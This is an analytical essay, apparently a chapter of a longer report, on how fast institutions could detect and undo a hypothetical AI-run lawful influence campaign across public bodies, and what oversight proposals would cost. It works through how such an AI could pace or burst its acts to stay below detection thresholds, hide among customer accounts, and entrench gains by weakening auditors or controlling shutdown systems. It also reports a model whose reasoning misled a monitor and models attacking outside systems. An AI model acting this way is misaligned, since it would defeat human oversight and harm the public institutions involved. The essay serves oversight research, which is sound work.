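The longest delays usually come before anyone notices a problem. Economists have measured these delays best for cartels, groups of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide a market. As in the invented campaign, each of a cartel's sales looks normal by itself, but the agreement behind them is illegal. Harrington and Wei report in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that most studies put the average life of a discovered cartel at five to seven years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) found in *What Determines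 Cartel Success?* that many cartels broke up in less than a year, while many others lasted much longer.

Some cartels end before anyone finds them, so a cartel's duration can be shorter than its detection lag. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* found that in about half of the cases, the firms seemed to have stopped colluding before one of them approached the Commission.

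Harrington and Wei separate the two ways a cartel can end. In their basic model, it collapses in any given year with probability *c*. If it doesn't collapse, the authorities discover it with probability *d*. The average duration in years is then:

Average duration = 1 / (*c* + *d* − *c* × *d*)

Data on discovered cartels can show the yearly chance that a cartel ends, but not how much of that chance comes from discovery rather than collapse. Harrington and Wei estimate the total at 17% a year, which corresponds to an average life of about six years. If 10% of cartels collapsed by themselves each year, the yearly chance of discovery would be only about 8%. Many earlier studies had treated a similar total, about 15%, as the chance of getting caught, and Harrington admits he made the same mistake.

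Harrington and Wei also tested whether discovered cartels are typical of all cartels. If every cartel faced the same risks, the discovered ones would be like a random sample, and their average duration would be right for all cartels. Cartels differ, which biases the estimate only modestly. The starting dates may cause a larger error, since authorities often know only the earliest date they can prove, and the cartel may be older.

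Better enforcement can shorten these delays. According to a study described in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, cartels that formed after a 2002 reform lasted 65% less time on average than those that formed before it. The same reduction would shorten an average of six years to about two, which is still twice as long as the invented campaign.

### From a complaint to a working remedy

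Proving a case takes years even when one of the culprits confesses. The European Commission's cartel investigations in 2017–2019 lasted 5.5 years on average, or 6.2 years from the day a cartel member applied for leniency. *Cartels 2025* (Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley, 2025) estimates that a first appeal typically adds two to four years and a second appeal one or two more. The last court ruling on a cartel that ran for six years could therefore come well over a decade after the cartel began.

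The US case over Google's search engine shows how long a government can wait for a remedy after winning. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) records that the government and 11 states sued on October 20, 2020, and that other states followed. On August 5, 2024, the court found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. After a second trial on remedies, the court issued its final judgment on December 5, 2025, 16 months after that finding.

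The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but Google did not yet have to give its rivals any data. By late May, nobody had settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies counted as competitors (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). At a hearing on October 30, six years after the first complaint, the judge was concerned that the preparations were still taking so long (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

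An appeal could still undo all of this. Google gave notice of its appeal in January 2026, and the appeals court usually decides about a year after such a notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). This case will probably take longer because the court scheduled arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

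Some of the slowness protects people. Search data can reveal a lot about a person's life, so the privacy rules are worth getting right. Google argues that it won on merit, and that there is no evidence its customers would have chosen a rival without the disputed agreements. If the appeals court agrees, a faster remedy would have punished a company for making a better product. The software company in the invented example could make the same argument, and might sincerely believe it.

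An agency that thought it depended too heavily on one supplier could choose another when the contract came up for renewal, without having to prove a violation. It could therefore avoid the slowest stages in the table if it wanted to act and somebody noticed the dependence early enough.

### How much AI agents can do in a few days

The clearest measure of how fast a large group of AI agents can work comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. They finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

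If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or nearly 500 years of full-time work for one person. While solving the problem, they sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second, and produced about 130 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). Even if planning and drafting each of the invented campaign's 400 acts took a million tokens, the campaign would use only about 0.3% as many tokens as the mathematics problem did.

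However, speed at mathematics may not carry over to influence. A proof is either valid or not, so the agents had a precise target and a way to check their work. OpenAI's staff also helped by moving agents from other problems to this one after a promising result, and by passing useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI performs better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. In their test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Winning over an agency is also open-ended, and an AI might wait months to find out whether a letter had any effect.

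Agents that deal with people have worked much more slowly than the mathematicians. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, put one in charge of a café. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers by itself. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer.

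Luna was much slower to fire someone. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna spent months giving an employee warnings and extra training before recommending dismissal. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The agent's caution caused the delay, so more computing power wouldn't have helped.

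### Influence has to wait for human calendars

Even an AI that made decisions quickly would have to wait for human processes such as hiring. The average US federal agency took 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, and the official target is under 80. GAO OIG, the internal watchdog of the Government Accountability Office, found that GAO took about 103 days to hire for its most important occupations.

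Contracting can be faster. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from asking for offers to awarding the contract for defense purchases above $250,000. The median fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, Federal News Network reported. For purchases above $50 million, the median rose by 70 days, so large decisions may be getting slower while routine ones speed up.

Kapoor and colleagues think delays like these will limit how fast AI transforms society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but people and organizations to change more slowly. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan predicted that the effects would take decades, not months or years. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that a change on the scale of electricity would be far from normal even if it took that long.

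Many chief executives of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome such barriers, according to Kapoor and colleagues, who call this rival view technological determinism. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that preparing for advanced AI is urgent, and that the essay Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute has stayed popular mainly because people want it to be true. But the essay could still be right even if that explains its popularity, and the figures on hiring and contracts support at least part of its argument.

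But the argument about slow organizations applies best to changes that require millions of people to work differently, whereas the invented campaign only needs 30 public bodies to buy advice and hire staff as they usually do. An AI could also start many acts at once. At 32 days each, 60 contracts would take more than five years if done one after another, but 32 days if done at the same time. The 40 hires would take about 101 days. With these delays, the campaign would take a little over three months, which is still faster than most of the responses in the table.

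Even three months may be too short an estimate, because an AI can't make a public body advertise a job or invite bids, so it would have to use whatever vacancies and contracts came up. Elections and annual budgets would slow it further, since missing one could mean waiting a year or more for the next.

### A faster campaign is easier to see

Acting quickly would make the AI's campaign somewhat easier to detect. Over a year, the campaign's pooled signal without links is 0.12 standard deviations. If the same campaign took two weeks, the background of ordinary acts would be 26 times smaller, or about 38,500, so the signal would rise by a factor of √26, or about 5.1, to 0.61.

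Time pressure makes detection harder for the watchdog. If someone could link the acts perfectly as they happened, the first 100 would be enough for a signal of 3 standard deviations (0.3 × √100). The last column shows how much of the campaign would remain after those 100 acts, assuming a steady pace.

| Length of campaign | Ordinary acts in that time | Signal without links, in deviations | Time left after 100 acts |
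|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 9 months |
| 101 days | 277,000 | 0.23 | 76 days |
| 2 weeks | 38,500 | 0.61 | 10.5 days |
| 88 hours | 10,000 | 1.2 | 66 hours |

On these figures, speed would help the AI more than it would hurt it. A signal of 0.61 is far too weak for anyone to notice without links, and an 88-hour campaign reaches only 1.2. The signal would reach 3 deviations only if all 400 acts happened within about 10 hours. Speed also cuts the time a watchdog has to interrupt the campaign from nine months to less than two weeks. Acutus was exposed in 116 days. An exposure that quick would come about a third of the way through a year-long campaign, but more than three months after a two-week campaign had ended.

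Harrington and Wei estimated that a cartel's chance of being discovered in a given year is at most 17%. If an AI influence campaign faced the same yearly chance, and discovery depended only on the passage of time, its chance of being discovered within two weeks would be below 1%. The real chance would be higher, because a burst of activity is itself a clue.

That clue might be easier to use than the oddness of any single act. If ordinary activity varied only by chance, a typical two weeks would have about 38,500 acts, give or take 196. The campaign's 300 texts would raise that total by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 if they were spread over a year. In practice, an analyst who misjudged ordinary activity by 1% would be off by 385 acts, which is more than all the texts. The target agency would be better placed to notice the campaign, because texts about its software would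 arrive at 150 a week, instead of about six a week if spread over a year.

Natural bursts of activity could hide even that. Many letters arrive just before a consultation closes, and many public bodies rush to spend their remaining budgets at the end of the year. If the AI chose two weeks that were five times as busy as usual, its signal would fall from 0.61 to about 0.27. Letters and contracts are also most likely to affect a decision in those weeks.

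An AI could combine the two approaches by spending a year on the contracts and hires, then sending all 300 texts in the two weeks before the agency chose its software. The texts would give a signal of only 0.46 without links, and nobody would see the campaign at full strength until shortly before the decision. But the longer the preparation takes, the more likely it is that a rival notices its lost sales or that the developer retrains the model for an unrelated reason.

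### Which gains people could undo later

Late discovery would matter less if people could reverse what the campaign had achieved. The Google judgment sets a one-year limit on deals that make the company's search engine the default, so that its position is easier to challenge. Rivals may also license Google's search results for five years. In the first year they can use those results for at most 40% of their US searches, and the limit then falls to encourage them to build their own search engines. Reversing the effects of the monopoly would therefore take at least five years from the day a rival signed a license.

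The states that sued Google doubt that the one-year limit is enough and want the appeals court to ban all payments for default status. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) reports their argument that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google keeps the money and users it gained through unlawful conduct even after the conduct stops. An AI could similarly build up advantages, such as contacts and a good reputation, and reuse them after one campaign had failed.

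Some gains in the invented campaign would be easy to reverse. The public bodies could stop hiring the consultants, and critics could answer the texts. Changing the data formats back would be more expensive, and the cost would grow as new records accumulated. The 40 hires would be harder still to undo, because an agency couldn't fairly dismiss qualified people who had done nothing wrong. Many of them would probably keep preferring the software they knew.

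Other gains would be permanent. If the software gave an AI access to confidential files, nobody could take back the information it had already passed on. An AI with enough influence could also make its gains harder to reverse, for instance by persuading a government to cut its audit office's budget or to give the AI control of the systems needed to shut it down. If people discovered the influence only after that, they might be unable to undo it.

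Institutions can reverse a gain only if they detect it and respond before it becomes permanent. Suppose the agency keeps its old system, and a few people who can run it, for two years after adopting the new software. If someone recognizes the campaign after 12 months, as with a typical workplace fraud, and the agency needs six months to respond, it can still switch back. If no one recognizes the campaign for five years, as with many cartels, the old system will be gone, and the agency will have to build or buy a new one while still depending on the software it wants to replace.

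## Changes that would make a pattern visible, and their costs

An institution can stop a lawful influence campaign early only if it holds the relevant records and has a reason to compare them. Auditors, courts and platforms usually lack at least one of these. Each proposal below would supply one or both, and most would also expose much innocent activity.

| Proposal | What it joins | Who looks | What triggers action | What it would miss |
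|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for AI agents | Acts by one agent or account | Procurement offices, platforms | One account behind many names | Work that people sign themselves |
| Linked public records | Contracts, owners, lobbying, jobs | Auditors | A shared owner, address or beneficiary | People with no ties to one another |
| Analysis of AI companies' logs | Requests from many customers | The AI company | A suspicious group of conversations | Models that run elsewhere |
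| Warning indicators | Evidence of AI misbehavior | Governments, AI companies | A preset warning level | Conduct that looks normal |
| Incident-reporting laws | Incidents at several developers | State regulators | Serious harm, or a model that deceives its developer | Lawful acts without such harm |
| A pattern-finding body | Whatever the law lets it see | Its own analysts | Thresholds it sets | Records it can't obtain |

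### Identifiers for AI agents and disclosure of AI use

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, like an aircraft's registration number. An investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to contact about that instance. A procurement website could require an identifier with every bid an agent submits, and alert staff if one account was bidding for many supposedly independent firms.

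The benefit depends on what the identifier reveals. The table below uses the invented campaign of 400 acts among a million. It assumes that AI helps with half of all acts and that the model behind the campaign helps with 30%.

| What the identifier reveals | Acts that share it | Pooled signal, in deviations |
|---|---|---|
| That AI helped | 500,000 | 0.17 |
| Which model helped | 300,000 | 0.22 |
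| Which account, if one account did everything | 400 | 6.0 |
| Which account, if 400 customers' accounts did one act each | 1 | 0.3 |

Identifiers would expose an operator who ran everything from one account, but not a model that worked through ordinary customers or a consultant who pasted an AI's draft into a report and signed it.

Rules that make people disclose AI use in lobbying or public comments would be weaker still, because many honest authors also use AI. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. But it exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, and that exemption would probably cover most of the campaign's 300 texts.

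Checking who sent each comment would stop cruder campaigns. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to US regulators about internet rules in 2017 were fake. One college student sent 7.7 million of them. The commenters in the hypothetical campaign are real people, so they would pass an identity check.

### Joining the records governments already hold

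The UK's National Fraud Initiative compares payrolls, supplier payments and company directorships across public bodies. It can reveal, for example, that an employee secretly runs a supplier. Staff then check whether each match is a real problem. The law governing the initiative forbids using the data to find patterns that suggest only that someone might commit fraud in the future.

Neither ownership registers nor a search for shared names and addresses would link the acts in the hypothetical campaign, because all they have in common is the product they favor. Analysts could instead group contracts, hires and consultation responses by the product that stood to gain, without knowing who was behind them.

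If they did this for 5,000 products, the most unusual innocent group would typically score about 3.6 standard deviations by chance. The campaign would exceed that only if fewer than about 700 ordinary acts favored the same product. With 10,000 ordinary acts, the campaign would score about 1.2. This method might therefore work for obscure software but not for a market leader.

Employment records would be the most intrusive part of such a database, because public bodies would have to record which programs each recruit knew and who told them about the vacancy. Leaving out the 40 hires would make the campaign barely harder to detect, so a government could reasonably do without these records.

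### Searching an AI company's logs

AI companies can already search for patterns without having staff read every conversation. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude summarizes a chosen attribute of each conversation, such as the task the user requested. The system groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio matched them to the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

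Clio normally shows analysts only large groups of conversations, stripped of private details. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes those limits and lets a few authorized staff trace a group back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but reviewers concluded that the accounts were coordinating abuse and removed them. This is a rare example of a watchdog acting on a pattern of individually permitted acts, though Anthropic already had a rule against coordinated abuse.

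Clio would probably miss the invented campaign if analysts grouped conversations by task, because the bids and letters would be sorted into separate groups with others of their kind. But analysts could choose a different attribute, such as which product each answer recommends when the user hasn't mentioned one, and compare the results with another company's model. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a billion would cost roughly $490,000 at the same rate.

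Privacy protections limit what this kind of search can find. If the campaign took 2,000 conversations and the company analyzed a random 1% of its traffic, the sample would include about 20 of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size for a group, so Clio's ordinary settings would remove these 20.

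*Urania* (2025) objects that Clio's privacy protection depends on how well a language model follows instructions, which makes the protection hard to define precisely. It proposes differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would barely change if any one record were missing. A strong guarantee also makes small groups harder to see.

Logs can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some safeguards did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors generated about 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations, so reviewers could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts.

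Even after a complete search, a company needs a rule to enforce. In 2024 Anthropic's policy banned using Claude for lobbying or trying to influence officials, so some of the campaign's letters might have broken it. In 2025 the company narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The change was reasonable, since most people who want help writing to an official are doing nothing wrong, but honest letters no longer break the rules.

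Innocent users would often look suspicious. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's other safety filters and found that the filters often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications. The campaign's 40 hires would be hidden among such requests.

### Warning indicators

Intelligence services use lists of warning signs to anticipate threats such as missile launches. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI systems that people can no longer control. An indicator is a behavior to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has happened. The framework, from the Institute for Security and Technology, has seven indicators:

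- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift in a model's behavior

The warning level runs from 0 to 5. It rises as these behaviors move from laboratory tests to isolated incidents and then to widespread ones. Level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect that models may gain influence gradually, in "subtle, compounding ways". Yet their indicators would mostly overlook a lawful influence campaign, which could succeed without raising the warning level. Their resource indicator covers only resources "beyond authorized boundaries", whereas the invented campaign wins its contracts with the buyers' permission. Their scheming indicator fits better, but the main evidence they suggest is missing or fabricated reasoning, which a public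 body would rarely see.

Outcome-based indicators would suit this problem better. A government could regularly measure how much public bodies depend on single suppliers, as value-for-money auditors occasionally do. If that dependence passed a preset level, a review would begin whether or not anyone suspected a campaign. Suppliers that became dominant because their products were good would trigger reviews too, so the response should be one that does little harm if nothing is wrong, such as paying to keep a second supplier available.

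### Whether a lawful campaign counts as an incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly identical, and cover four situations:

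- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

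The invented campaign would almost certainly not qualify. It kills and injures nobody, and a gradual gain in influence is not a catastrophic risk as these laws define it. Even a campaign that caused over $1 billion in property damage would qualify only if its 400 acts counted as one incident. The deception category doesn't require actual harm, but the AI could run the whole campaign without deceiving its developer.

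California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one occurred. Neither deadline helps if nobody looks for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about a problem, and that Anthropic's search showed how expensive finding out is.

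Members of the public can also submit reports, but neither state's office has to review them. Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Outsiders will see only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, so a journalist or rival company couldn't use the reports to link separate acts.

Lawmakers could extend the duty to cover evidence that a model steers many customers toward an outcome its developer did not intend, even if nobody has suffered harm. Someone would also have to check that developers look for such evidence. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that a similar Illinois law adds independent audits, which could include that check.

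### A body responsible for patterns that belong to no one else

A new body could look for patterns that no existing institution is responsible for finding. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council for a similar purpose in 2010, after a crisis in which risks had built up across the financial system without any one regulator being responsible for them. A similar body for influence could combine auditors' findings on dependence, AI companies' reports and complaints from rival suppliers. It might have the power to publish warnings but not to punish anyone.

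American fusion centers, which combine reports from local police and federal agencies, are a less encouraging precedent. A 2012 Senate inquiry reviewed 610 of their draft reports from a 13-month period. It found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat, and the Department of Homeland Security had canceled nearly a third of the drafts. One draft concerned books that a Muslim community group had recommended to its members. Staff whose job is to find patterns may write up lawful reading when they have nothing more serious to report.

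A narrow mandate would reduce that danger. The body could start by reviewing outcomes, such as an agency's dependence on one supplier, and examine individual acts only if it found something that the product's quality and price didn't explain.

### What decades of money-laundering reports have achieved

Banks already report suspicious patterns on a huge scale. Their software flags unusual transactions, staff review the alerts, and the bank files a report if the activity still looks suspicious, even without proof of a crime. A national agency pools the reports for investigators to search. The ban on splitting deposits also makes one common pattern illegal in itself.

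In fiscal year 2023, the US Treasury's FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million routine reports of large cash transactions. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts the year before and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of its reports. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. The banks employed 14,000 people and spent $2.4 billion on this work.

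The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure leaves out investigators who search the database without contacting a bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six law enforcement agencies had used such reports in investigations. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further.

Estimates put the share of criminal money that authorities stop at around 1% or less. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seized or froze around 0.2%. Europol estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol calculated that anti-money-laundering controls affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what they recovered.

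These estimates don't count the crimes that the controls deter or the extra trouble that the controls cause criminals. Even so, a similar system for influence would probably do worse. Money-laundering investigators can look for the crime that produced the money, such as drug dealing, and drop the case if they find none. A lawful influence campaign has no underlying crime, so an investigator might never be able to confirm or dismiss a suspicion.

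Heavier penalties for missing a campaign might make the reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that if fines are too high, banks report so much that the valuable information gets lost. An AI company that faced large fines for overlooking a campaign would have the same reason to report every cluster of similar letters.

### Costs to people who have done nothing wrong

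In the earlier false-alarm example, a reasonably good test flagged about five innocent groups in each round of searching. If each group contained 400 people, about 2,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. US law forbids banks to tell customers that they have reported them, so an innocent customer has no chance to explain. Innocent people on a secret register of suspected influence would have no chance to explain either.

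Errors in linking records can do serious damage. Australia's Robodebt program compared welfare payments with tax records and assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. A federal judge found that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. US law offers some protection against this by generally requiring agencies that match records for federal benefits to verify the result independently and notify the person before cutting off payments.

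Searching for links between people also threatens their freedom to associate. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights group to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had lost jobs and faced threats. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep them confidential. A database of who wrote to an agency and which letters resembled one another would raise similar objections.

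Governments could also use such a system against opponents. In 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, accused FinCEN of giving banks material after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol that suggested searching customers' transactions for terms such as "MAGA" and "Trump". Investigators had real crimes to solve, but those terms would also match payments by many ordinary Trump supporters.

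Proposals that begin with public outcomes or a model's own answers put far fewer citizens under suspicion, though they produce weaker evidence about who is responsible. Reviewers can examine why 30 public bodies depend on the same data format without listing everyone who praised it. A developer can compare two models' answers to the same requests without identifying the customers.

### Using AI to watch AI

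Any of these searches would involve far more text than people could read, so AI would have to do most of the searching. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents in which Claude attacked outside systems. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. A newer kind, which reviews transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation, where no real harm could occur.

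The watched model's explanations seem to have been the problem. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. A watchdog looking for influence might also do better if it ignored a model's stated reasons. But it would need to see acts from many accounts together, because each act looks ordinary by itself.

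The monitor also has to be independent of the model it monitors. Clio relies on Claude to summarize conversations, so it would be a poor way to investigate Claude. A different company's model would be safer, although strong models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes. An older, weaker model is easier to trust but might miss a subtle pattern. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested a compromise in which a weaker, trusted model picks out a stronger model's most suspicious work for people to review.

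A developer that controls its own monitoring, including the choice of monitor, records and threshold, could miss a problem through carelessness or self-interest. Anthropic has given the evaluation group METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate its incidents, initially for eight weeks. A permanent outside body could go further by keeping its own copy of selected logs and choosing its own models to search them.

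That body could test its watcher by adding artificial campaigns to a copy of the records. If the watcher found 27 of 30, its true success rate on campaigns of that type would probably be between 73% and 98%. The watcher could do much worse against a real campaign, because the testers can only add patterns they have thought of.
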